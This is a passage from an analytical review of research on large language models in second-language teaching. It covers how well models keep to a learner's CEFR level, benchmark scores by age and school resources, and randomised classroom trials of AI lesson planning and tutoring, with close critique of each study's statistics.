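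Belay and colleagues tested only small open models, which schools can run cheaply. They did not score Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the conversations used to train those models, so the most useful comparison is also missing. If Gemini was good enough to write the training conversations, a learner with internet access might do better to ask it directly. Teachers who speak these languages could settle this by marking answers from Gemini and the small models without knowing which model wrote each one.

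## Do models adapt to the learner's level, age and circumstances?

A teacher who asks a model for an A1 text has no quick way to check its level. The CEFR doesn't define how long an A1 sentence is, or whether "umbrella" is an A1 word. Researchers who test how well models adapt to a learner's level therefore have to decide for themselves what features a text at each level should have.

### Measuring the level of a text

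| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Share of words above the learner's level | Misses hard phrases made of easy words |
| Grammar profile | Sentence length and structures, compared with typical texts at that level | Depends on which texts count as typical |
| Classifier | The level predicted by a program trained on labelled texts | Has little to go on in a short reply |
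| Learners' reports | What real learners say they understood | Slow and expensive |

An A2 learner may know every word in "She got over it in the end" and still not understand it. A word list would accept the sentence for that level, and many classifiers probably would too. The classifier in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) started from 44 measurable features of texts that experts had labelled by CEFR level. The best version needed only six, none of which detects idioms: three readability formulas, the variety of the vocabulary, the share of pronouns and the average word length.

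### Why asking for "A1" may not be enough

Most people will just name the learner's level in the request. *Retcon* (2026), which presents a prompt-based technique for controlling conversations, includes a fuller prompt that describes each level to the model. The model should use "only the most basic simple words and extremely short sentences" with an A1 student and "extremely complex vocabulary" with a C2 student.

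The A1 instruction is sensible, but it doesn't define which words are basic. The C2 instruction is odd, because a C2 learner can understand difficult vocabulary but doesn't need it in a chat about the weekend.

A prompt also has to keep working after the first reply. *Alignment drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for interactive Spanish tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) found that tutors prompted with a CEFR level gradually moved away from it in simulated conversations. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) found the same drift when real students talked to a chatbot in Japanese. A likely cause is that models tend to continue in the style of the conversation so far, so one reply that is slightly too hard makes the next more likely to be too hard as well.

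### Japanese conversation for beginners

Jin and colleagues recruited six university students of Japanese, five of them at roughly A1 or A2. Each student had four spoken conversations of six turns with the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, without knowing which method was controlling its level:

- a short prompt that described the student in a few words, such as "absolute beginner";
- a detailed prompt with a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions that the student knew;
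- a program that took five possible replies and chose the one with the fewest hard words;
- FUDGE, a technique that steers the model while it is writing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a score. FUDGE adds a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence that starts this way will end up at the right level. It then blends the two scores:

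**final score = λ × classifier's score + (1 − λ) × model's score**

Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.8, which gives the classifier four times as much weight as the model. They limited the choice to the model's 50 most likely tokens, which probably helped keep the replies fluent. Fluency got much worse when λ was above 0.9.

After each reply, the students highlighted the words they hadn't understood and said whether they had followed the overall meaning.

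| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

FUDGE reached 83.3%, compared with 58.3% for the detailed prompt and 39.4% for the weaker one. Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 39.4% and conclude that prompting alone fails, but the gain over the detailed prompt was 25 points.

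The sample is also very small. Each method produced 36 replies from only six people, and a student who gets confused in one turn may struggle with the next. Three ratings are probably missing too, because 39.4% is not a possible share of 36 but matches 13 out of 33. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, though the direction is believable. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier study in which difficulty control had little effect on 160 learners of English, but none of those learners described themselves as A1 and fewer than 12% as A2. Beginners probably benefit most, because more advanced learners can cope with a few unknown words.

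The study's results also depended heavily on the measure. A classifier that predicted the level of each reply placed replies from the detailed prompt closer to the target level than replies from FUDGE, although students understood the FUDGE replies far better. Across all the replies, the classifier's errors had a correlation of 0.40 with students' failure to understand, while a standard readability score had almost no correlation with it (−0.17).

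Jin and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, the share of words above the learner's level, which had a correlation of 0.78. But they calculated this share from words the students themselves had highlighted, and a student who highlights half the words in a reply will probably also say they didn't understand it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a program with a word list would predict understanding equally well. They did use a word list in simulated conversations across all five levels of the Japanese proficiency test, where FUDGE at the same setting reduced the share of hard words only from 15.7% to 13.3%.

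### A word list for English classes in China

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation*, built a speaking-practice system for Chinese schoolchildren. They used China's standards for English instead of the CEFR and sorted the vocabulary of school textbooks into four levels, from the first four years of primary school to senior high school. Pupils at the lowest level know only about 600 words.

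They then measured how often a model's replies went beyond the pupil's vocabulary, not counting names or hard words that had already come up in the conversation. The table gives the results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with quality ratings from GPT-5.1.

| Method | Vocabulary violations | Quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No special method | 41.7% | 4.06 |
| Full word list in the prompt | 45.4% | 4.15 |
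| Blocking words that are not on the list | 9.4% | 4.00 |
| Training on sample dialogues | 23.2% | 4.07 |
| Training with rewards | 9.4% | 4.30 |

Giving the model the whole list of allowed words did not help, apparently because a small model can't check each word against a list of hundreds while holding a conversation. Blocking words that weren't on the list worked much better, but it sometimes made the model's sentences unnatural or ungrammatical.

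The last method rewarded the model for staying within the list, using words from the pupil's own level and varying its replies. When Yuan and colleagues trained another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the vocabulary reward alone, its violations fell from 55.3% to 2.6%, but its diversity score also fell from 0.72 to 0.39 and its quality score from 4.23 to 3.84. A tutor can avoid hard words by saying the same few safe things to everyone, but that doesn't help a child who needs practice. With all the rewards, Llama kept its original variety and broke the vocabulary limit in 6.8% of cases.

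These percentages are not comparable with the Japanese ones. Jin and colleagues count individual words, whereas Yuan and colleagues appear to count dialogues with at least one word that is too hard, so longer replies have more chances to fail. This may be why the untrained Llama did worst with senior high school pupils (64.3%). They have the longest word list, but they also get replies of 20 to 30 words, about twice as long as those for the youngest pupils.

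Two of the Qwen results are identical to the second decimal place (9.36%), which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Either way, the separate Llama result makes it likely that reward training works. It is less clear that the training helps children, because the learners in the study were simulated and the training rewarded the model for keeping to the same kind of word list that the test used to measure success.

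### Arabic essays at six levels

In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) asked GPT-4o to write Arabic essays using five kinds of prompt. They compared the essays with a profile of each CEFR level, based on about 40 features such as sentence length, vocabulary variety and how deeply clauses are nested. For this comparison, a score of 1 means the essays differ from the average in the same pattern as the profile, 0 means no relationship, and a negative score means they differ in the opposite direction. A second score compares the essays' predicted reading difficulty with the expected difficulty.

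| What the prompt contained | Match with the profiles | Match on reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| CEFR level | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Level and guidance on sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Level and words to include | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Level, structure and words | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Naming the level in the prompt helped a great deal, and describing the sentence structure helped more, but adding a word list made the match with the profiles worse. Rabih and colleagues suggest that the model built its sentences around the required words instead of writing naturally at the right level. In their abstract, they credit vocabulary constraints with the best scores (0.91 and 0.99), but their results tables give those scores to the prompt that described structure without a word list.

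The model performed worst at B1. When the prompt gave only the level, the B1 essays scored −0.22 because they came out more like B2. Even with guidance on structure, they scored −0.23. The two levels are close together in the profiles, with sentences averaging 15.7 words at B1 and 17.5 at B2, compared with 6.1 at A1. A slip from B1 to B2 may therefore matter less to a reader than the negative score suggests.

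A bigger problem is that Rabih and colleagues built the profiles mostly from synthetic essays (3,220 of 3,428). No student essays represent A1 or C2, and only seven represent A2. A high score at A1 therefore means that GPT-4o matches other machine-written examples of beginners' Arabic.

The essays also show what people at each level can write, which is usually simpler than what they can read, so a text that matches a B1 student's own writing could be too easy as reading practice. The scores compare averages over many essays, but a teacher uses one at a time. Easy and hard essays could cancel out in the average, and the teacher could still get an unsuitable text.

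### Which methods help, and do newer models still need them?

The most effective methods control the model's word choice as it generates text or train the model to stay within a level. A company that runs an open model can use both. A teacher using a chatbot on a website can't use FUDGE, a method of the first kind, because it needs the model's scores for each possible token.

The Arabic results suggest that teachers can write better prompts by describing the sentences they want, for example "one idea per sentence, no more than eight words", instead of pasting in a vocabulary list. Repeating the learner's level during a long conversation probably also helps, because models can drift from it. Neither suggestion has direct support from a trial with English learners.

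None of these studies shows whether the newest models have closed the gap. Their main tests used Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old. Yuan and colleagues collected human ratings of overall quality for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0, but published no vocabulary counts for either. Current models follow long instructions much better, so they would probably stay closer to a word list. Drift may be harder to eliminate, since Graf and colleagues found that even GPT-5.2 answered slightly worse in a conversation than when given the same request alone. Jin and colleagues released their code and annotation tools, so it would be fairly easy to repeat their test with a current model and more beginners.

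### Do models do worse with younger learners?

L2-Bench includes newer models and covers age and resources as well as level. Knight and Edgell report that the nine models did "noticeably worse" with younger or lower-level learners and in settings with few resources. In the full paper, Edgell and colleagues more cautiously describe the differences among the top models as modest, and their scores by age support this more cautious account.

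| Model | Adult | Tertiary | Upper-secondary | Lower-secondary | Primary | Primary minus adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.1% | 86.9% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 86.3% | +0.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 85.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 84.1% | 85.2% | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 83.5% | 84.6% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 82.3% | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.1% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 81.3% | +0.2 |
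| Kimi K2.5 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 78.9% | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 81.4% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 80.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 69.0% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 62.7% | −3.9 |
| Magistral Small | 51.3% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 42.1% | 49.4% | −1.9 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.3% for primary classes and 86.1% for adults, and its scores for all five groups were within a point of each other. Five of the nine models did slightly better with primary classes than with adults. Even Qwen3 32B's 3.9-point lower score with primary classes could be due to chance, given that there were 106 primary tasks.

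Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest, or joint lowest, on tasks for lower-secondary pupils (roughly ages 11 to 14). The dip is too small to matter for the large models, but Magistral Small scored 9 points lower with these pupils than with adults, about twice the gap that chance would explain. Edgell and colleagues don't offer a reason, but the lower-secondary tasks may include more of the long, structured documents that small models handle badly.

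Equal scores don't prove that the best models adapt equally well to children, because the age criterion has more weight in primary tasks. This can raise a strong model's score there by about two points, which could hide slightly weaker work on the other criteria.

### Do models do worse in poorly resourced schools?

| Model | High resources (151 tasks) | Mixed (66) | Low resources (39) | Low minus high |
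|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.6% | 88.1% | 85.7% | −0.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 85.7% | 88.1% | 86.9% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 83.3% | 81.3% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 78.8% | 78.6% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 78.2% | −0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 77.1% | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 80.5% | 76.8% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.1% | 56.3% | 50.9% | −7.2 |
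| Magistral Small | 40.2% | 39.9% | 35.0% | −5.2 |

Eight of the nine models scored lower in low-resource settings than in well-resourced ones, while GPT 5.4 scored higher. The eight lower scores are not separate pieces of evidence for Knight and Edgell, because all nine models answered the same 39 low-resource tasks. If those tasks happened to be a little harder for some other reason, nearly every model would score lower on them.

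With only 39 tasks, each score is also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.7's task scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the standard error is 11 ÷ √39, or just under 1.8 points. Its low-resource score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, far more than the 0.9-point gap between its low-resource and high-resource scores. For Qwen3 32B the uncertainty is more than 6 points, and its 7.2-point gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. To measure a difference to within 2 points for the best model, the benchmark would need about 220 tasks of each kind.

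Five of the nine models scored highest in mixed settings. For the remaining four, scores in mixed settings fell between those for the other two settings, as expected if scarce resources made tasks harder.

The small models scored much lower on tasks that specify a school's resources, whether plentiful or scarce, so the effect is not mainly about poverty. About a quarter of the tasks specify resources, and scores on the rest can be estimated from the published averages. Magistral Small averaged about 39% on tasks that specify resources and 55% on the rest, and Qwen3 32B averaged 57% and 69%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 79% on both. One plausible reason for the small models' lower scores is that tasks specifying resources more often call for full lesson plans, which take more work than short answers.

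Knight and Edgell ask whether AI works best for learners who are already advantaged, but these scores don't measure that. A more direct test would count how often each model's answers depend on equipment the school doesn't have.

### The missing scores by CEFR level

Level is the only part of Knight and Edgell's statement without published numbers to support it. Edgell and colleagues write that models struggle more with low-level learners, but the table they cite covers only resources. Neither their results sections nor the posts announcing the results and the dataset give scores by CEFR level.

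The open data should let researchers match each task's level to its scores. Edgell and colleagues say that users can filter the released tasks by the learner's age and level. The nine models' results are in *L2-bench results in EveryEvalEver format*, and the records of the runs are in *L2-bench inspect-ai logs*. Both are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, where users must agree to share their contact information before they can open the files.

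If the tasks were spread evenly over the six levels, Claude Opus 4.7's average at each level would be accurate to within about 1.6 points, which is precise enough to detect a large drop at A1. The researcher would have to analyse answers written for teachers separately from those written for learners, because the criterion on suitable language has far more weight when a learner will read the answer.

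L2-Bench has no word list or grammar profile, so the results would still depend on the judge's decision about whether the language suits the level. In the Japanese study, an automatic classifier was a poor guide to what beginners understood. An LLM judge may do better, but it would be worth asking some A1 and A2 learners to read the same answers before trusting it.

### When the request gives no age

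The biggest difference for the best models is between tasks that state the learners' age and tasks that don't. Edgell and colleagues don't publish a score for the second group, but simple arithmetic gives a good estimate. The five age groups in the table cover 88.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.3% on them, so they contribute 76.3 points to its overall score of 85.5%. The other 9.2 points have to come from the remaining 11.6% of the tasks:

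**9.2 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 79%**

The remaining tasks include four for pre-primary children, too few to matter. Rounding in the published figures could shift the estimates by about a point.

| Model | Age stated | No age stated (estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 79% | −7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 85% | 77% | −8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 79% | −5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 77% | −4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 77% | −4 |
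| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 74% | −6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 72% | −7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 69% | +4 |
| Magistral Small | 50% | 59% | +9 |

For Claude Opus 4.7, chance could explain a difference of about 2 points, but not 7. The tasks without an age are probably the same 112 tasks that Edgell and colleagues label as having minimal context, since each group makes up exactly 11.2% of the benchmark. They include the question from the learner who panics when speaking.

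The scoring may account for much of the gap. When a request includes the context, the rubric awards points for suiting it, and strong models probably earn most of those points easily. In the sample music lesson, 17 of the 68 points come from universal criteria of this kind. A model that earns all 17 and 80% of the rest scores 85%, but the same work would score 80% if those 17 points were excluded.

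Vague requests may also be harder to answer well. A good teacher would reply to "How can I help my students speak more?" by asking how old the students are and what level they have reached. In a single-turn test, a model that only asks those questions gets almost no credit, and a model that guesses the answers may guess wrong.

The small models show the opposite pattern, probably because the requests are often short questions with short answers, the same reason that Qwen3 32B did better with learners than with teachers.

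The paired test proposed earlier for these 112 tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. Meanwhile, a teacher using one of the large models risks little by adding details such as "B1, aged 13, no projector". A school that runs a small model on its own computers should first test it on some fully described requests, because the small models scored worst on those.

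## What happens when teachers and learners use these systems?

Benchmarks score what a model writes, so researchers run trials to find out how that writing affects a class. They give a tool to one group of teachers or learners, usually chosen at random, and compare them with a group that doesn't use it. They may measure how long teachers spend planning or how well students do in an exam taken without AI.

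Researchers usually express effects on learning in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' marks spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to above 58% of its members.

### Planning takes less time

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, commissioned two randomised trials of lesson planning with AI, and the National Foundation for Educational Research evaluated both. The EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* covers the newer trial, published in October 2026. Aila is a free planning tool from Oak National Academy, which publishes lessons that follow England's national curriculum. TeachingTimes' *EEF report shows teachers using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning time* and the teachers' magazine Tes covered the earlier trial, in which science teachers used ChatGPT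 with a guide to using it well.

| | ChatGPT trial (published December 2024) | Aila trial (autumn 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259 in 68 secondary schools | 464 in 108 primary schools |
| Lessons covered | Science in Years 7 and 8 | All subjects, ages 7 to 11 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI except Aila |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
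| Weekly planning time without it | 82 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Time with the tool, as a share of time without | 69% | 76% |

In the ChatGPT trial, a panel of teachers noticed no difference in quality between the two groups' lessons. In the Aila trial, the evaluators found the Aila group's resources no worse than the other group's.

Aila's smaller saving may be the more impressive, because teachers in the comparison group could use ChatGPT or anything else they liked. The 24% is therefore Aila's saving on top of any AI they already had.

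However, teachers in the Aila group used the tool for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week, which seems too few to explain a 24% cut in planning time. Even if Aila had eliminated all planning time for those lessons, they would normally have to take more than three times as long to plan as the average lesson. This is possible, since Oak designed Aila for planning from scratch, which takes longest, and teachers more often adapt something they already have. Teachers may also have recorded slightly shorter times in their weekly diaries because they knew they were testing a time-saving tool. Teachers who used Aila more saved more time, but keen teachers might both use a tool more and report more benefit from it.

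In both trials, teachers used the tools less as the ten weeks went on. In the Aila group, 81% tried the tool at least once, but according to the Education Endowment Foundation, fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully influenced their planning and teaching. New teachers and those less sure of their subject gained the most.

These are good trials of workload. Neither concerned language teaching in particular, and neither measured what pupils learned.

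### What happened to the students

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth followed students as well as teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Some teachers got an hour of training and a planning tool built on GPT-4o and the official curriculum, and some of those also got weekly emails encouraging them to use it. The rest taught as usual. Because colleagues share materials, the researchers randomised whole subject departments, 85 in all. Their analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools.

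After ten weeks, students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 46th percentile. Exam results did not change on average, but *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's essay reviewing the trial, reports that students of lower-performing teachers had exam results 0.13 SD lower and confidence 0.18 SD lower.

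The drop in motivation is small. The researchers did not measure motivation at the start, so they could not check that the groups began equal, although randomisation across 85 departments should have made them roughly similar. The finding about weaker teachers needs more caution.

- The researchers identified lower-performing teachers by the earlier marks of their students, compared with those of other teachers in the same department. A good teacher with a weak class would look the same as a poor teacher, so the harm may have more to do with struggling students than with struggling teachers.
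- Many exam scores were bunched near the top. Students in strong classes had little room to show a gain, which could make the tool look more harmful in weak classes than in strong ones.

The size of the study is also unclear. Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning* describes more than 500 teachers and 24 schools. These may be the numbers the researchers randomised, in which case more than half of the teachers dropped out of the analysis, and it would matter a lot whether they dropped out evenly across the groups.

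Still, the trial is worrying alongside the workload results from England, where new and less confident teachers saved the most time. This group probably overlaps with the lower-performing teachers in Turkey, so a school that judged a planning tool by the hours it saved could easily miss the harm to those teachers' students.

### Why a good plan can teach badly

L2-Bench's judge reads a lesson plan and stops there. In a classroom, a teacher has to carry the plan out.

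A lesson plan would get the same benchmark score whether the teacher wrote it or only skimmed it, but the difference can matter in class. Suppose a model writes an excellent B1 lesson on giving advice, which has students compare "you should" with "if I were you, I would", and the teacher skims it five minutes before the bell. Ten minutes into the lesson, the teacher discovers that half of the class has never met "if I were you". A teacher who had written the lesson would have noticed the problem while writing it, or would at least know which activity to drop to make time. The teacher who skimmed it has to improvise or press on.

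Kirschner calls the thinking involved in preparing lessons the central part of teaching, because it is how teachers come to understand the content and their students. He argues that a tool that removes this thinking saves time but leaves students worse off. The records from Turkey fit his argument. About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the tool were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and the median conversation contained only two prompts. But *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, an essay by a former Spanish teacher, points out that teachers may have reworked the results elsewhere, which the logs would not show.

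The same essay gives an example of what a teacher knows and a model doesn't. Spanish has more than one word for "brown", so a listening exercise from the internet may confuse a class by using a different one from the word they have learned. A teacher can avoid this by deciding on the language first and then asking AI to make a cartoon with it, rather than asking for "a listening exercise on colors". L2-Bench could score a model on whether it uses a word list in the request, but it can't score a teacher on whether they include one.

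Sungu told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, that teachers who use AI material lose their "personal voice" and that uniform lessons become boring. This is a guess, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, but it would explain why motivation fell even where exam results held up. It also matters in a language class, where students have to be willing to talk to the person in front of them.

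If the teacher's involvement is what counts, AI should do better when teachers shape it, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to build whatever AI help they thought best for their own courses. Across 7,200 students and three semesters, this improved results in supervised, in-person exams. Students were no more active in the courses and no more satisfied with them, so a survey would have missed the benefit. The researchers contrast this with earlier trials in which generic chatbots harmed learning, but those trials involved different students, courses and models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

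### Three trials with learners of English

There are fewer trials in which second-language learners use the models themselves. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback on English essays. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) is a World Bank evaluation of an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. *Generative AI and Oral Proficiency* (Mousazadeh, 2026) studied speaking practice in Iran.

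| | Learners | What the AI group did | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 459 secondary students | Revised an essay with an LLM's feedback | Revised without feedback | 0.19 SD on the revised essay |
| De Simone and colleagues | 1,328 students, aged about 15 | Twelve 90-minute sessions with Microsoft Copilot | Normal lessons only | 0.24 SD on an English test |
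| Mousazadeh | 380 students, aged 14 to 35 | 24 half-hour speaking sessions with ChatGPT | The same tasks with another learner | 1.20 SD on a speaking test |

Meyer and colleagues also found that the feedback made students more motivated and more positive. The gain in writing was modest and was measured on the same essay the feedback was about, so it doesn't show that the students' next essay would be better.

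The Nigerian trial is the best evidence on language learning. Students from nine public schools worked in pairs at a computer on a topic from that year's English course. A teacher gave them a starting prompt, then walked around and kept them on task without teaching the topic. The team wrote the prompts to make Copilot act as a tutor and hold back answers. Students who won places in the lottery also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's English exam than those who did not. The schools set this exam independently and it covered the whole year's content, so the gain did not come just from preparing for a special test.

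The main weakness is that the comparison group got no extra hours of English. Students in the programme were offered 18 extra hours and attended about 72% of them, or 13 hours. This is the right comparison for a ministry deciding whether to open its computer labs after school, but it doesn't show whether the same 13 hours with a teacher and a textbook would have worked as well.

There are other reasons to treat the size of the effect with caution:

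- **Missing students.** Only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the comparison group took the final test, and the main results use about half of the 1,328 students. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effects under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and they stayed positive.
- **One school.** A single school, Idia College, had a third of the students in the programme. Without it, the effect on the total score (which also covers AI and digital skills) falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues put this down to the smaller sample. But a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain and gives no reason for it to halve. The effect at Idia must have been around 0.6, and at the other eight schools about a quarter of that.
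- **The forecast.** The team estimates that a full school year would bring gains of between 1.2 and 2.2 SD. This assumes that the seventieth session would teach as much as the tenth, though nobody attended more than twelve.

Other problems would make the programme look less effective than it was. The power and internet failed at times, many students had trouble creating accounts, and some teachers let comparison students into the sessions. Students with better marks and those from richer families gained more, perhaps because some of the poorer students had hardly used a computer before.

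Mousazadeh's effect is about five times larger, which is not credible. According to the abstract, the ChatGPT group gained an average of 2.90 points out of 20, but the female students, who improved most, gained only 2.50. The results section gives the average as 2.35. The effect also looks large because Mousazadeh divided the difference between the groups by the spread of the students' gains. Dividing by the spread of their scores, which is more usual, gives about 0.65 SD.

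Even that figure is hard to interpret, because Mousazadeh did not assign students at random. ChatGPT also corrected mistakes, such as "he go" for "he goes", which a classmate at A2 often can't do. The gain could therefore come from the correction and not the conversation, in which case a partner with an answer sheet might do as well. Mousazadeh leaves "speech-enabled" models for future research, so the students may have typed to ChatGPT instead of speaking.

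Two smaller studies add limited evidence. In *ChatLearn* (2026), a system that gives non-native speakers language help while they chat with other people, users remembered significantly more expressions, though several said they focused on communicating rather than learning. In *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026), researchers watched students talk to a chatbot for six days but did not test them before or after, so the study does not show whether they learned. Several students said they would rather use the chatbot at home in private.

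### When the model does the learner's work

A learner who asks a model to write an email in English gets a better email but doesn't practise writing one. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured this effect in mathematics with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, another used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and a third had no AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports the results.

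| Group | Score while practising, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | No different |

The students with hints did more than twice as well in practice as those with no AI, but no better on the exam. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have seemed successful. The essay scores reported by Meyer and colleagues are more like practice scores than exam scores, because students wrote the essays with the feedback in front of them.

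In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in a supervised room, some with AI and some without. They then took tests without AI, one straight away and another a week later. Those who had used AI did better on both, though the gain was smaller after a week. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. The researchers randomised access to the AI but not how students used it. Students who ask a chatbot to explain things probably remember more anyway, which may account for part of this difference.

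Writing in a second language is a harder case than either. A history student who lets a model write an essay can still learn some history by reading it, but finding the words is most of the exercise for a language learner, so one who does the same has very little left to learn from. The risk is probably greatest in unsupervised homework. In Nigeria, a teacher was in the room and the prompts instructed Copilot to hold back answers, which may be why the programme worked.

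Help can also go on for too long. As Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz put it, support that "never fades fosters dependence". A chatbot that offers sentence starters to an A2 learner in September should have stopped by December, but a single-turn benchmark cannot test whether a chatbot withdraws help over time.

### Does a higher score mean more learning?

Nobody appears to have tested whether people learn more of a language with models that score higher on a language-teaching benchmark. Such evidence is rare for benchmarks of any kind. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that developers rarely showed that their tests measured the abilities they were said to measure (construct validity).

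StudentBench comes closest to measuring what happens when learners use these systems. Northcutt and colleagues reported that some models that ranked low for teaching quality still matched human tutors on GRE learning gains, but the data are too noisy to conclude that ratings of teaching quality don't matter.

An AI tutor counted as equivalent to human tutors if its students' gains were within about 4.1 percentage points of those of students with human tutors. Because the benefit of an hour of AI tutoring was only about 6 points, a model could teach much less than a human and still pass. Each model had about 160 sessions, and gains varied from student to student by about 16 points, so a gap between two models would have to reach roughly 3.5 points, more than half the benefit of tutoring, to be unlikely to arise by chance. With 13 models, the correlation between ratings and gains would have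 to be above about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, and noise in the gains would push it down. A real but moderate link between ratings and learning could easily have gone unnoticed.

The link may also be weak because most of the gain came from doing practice problems. In that case, the quality of the lesson plan would make little difference, at least within an hour. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that worked through practice problems alone, so their study cannot rule this out.

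A direct test for language teaching would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two models, a trial needs this many learners for each model:

***n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²**

If learners using one model gained 0.1 SD more than learners using another, a trial would need about 1,570 learners per model to detect the difference. Testing the learners' English beforehand might halve that number. Even so, a trial that large would be hard to justify just to separate the top two models on L2-Bench. It would make more sense to compare models with very different scores, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 32B, which are about 20 points apart. If learners did equally well with those two, the smaller gaps on the leaderboard would not matter to them.

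Much of language can be taught as separate items, which also allows smaller trials. A researcher could give each learner 40 new words, have one model teach 20 of them and another model teach the rest, and test all 40 two weeks later without AI. Comparing each learner's two sets of words removes the differences between people that make ordinary trials so large. This works for vocabulary and perhaps for single grammar points, but not for fluency, which can't be divided this way.

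### Why trials of old models still matter

The Nigerian students used GPT-4 in 2024, and the Turkish teachers used GPT-4o in 2025. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that models can go out of date before a long study of them is published.

Some of their findings are surely out of date. Any harm from wrong answers should be smaller now, and the technical trouble in Nigeria is not evidence about current phone apps. Speech technology has also improved, so a new trial of conversation practice could well show larger gains.

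The findings about people should last longer. Teachers in both English trials used their tool less as the weeks went by. In the Aila trial, this was because they seldom needed a whole lesson from scratch. A better model would write better lessons, but teachers would still seldom need a whole one. The two versions in Bastani and colleagues' trial ran on the same model, but only the one that gave students the answer when they asked lowered exam results. A more capable model makes asking for the answer more attractive, since its answers are more often right.

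Older trials are also more likely to have a comparison group that didn't use generative AI. The comparison teachers in the ChatGPT trial planned without it, while those in the Aila trial and the trial in Turkey could use any other AI tool they wanted. As AI becomes ordinary, classes without it will be harder to find, and researchers will mostly be comparing one AI tool with another. For some time, the Nigerian trial may remain among the best evidence of what AI adds to a language class that has none.

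## How reliable must a model be before a class uses it?

Before a class uses a model, a school needs to know how good its work is on average, how much the quality changes when someone repeats a request, and how often it makes a serious mistake. A benchmark average measures only the first. The three imaginary models below would all score 85%.

| Model | How its answers score | Average |
|---|---|---|
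| A | Every answer gets 85% | 85% |
| B | The same request gets 70% on one try and 100% on the next | 85% |
| C | 97 answers in 100 get 87%, and the other three get 20% | 85% |

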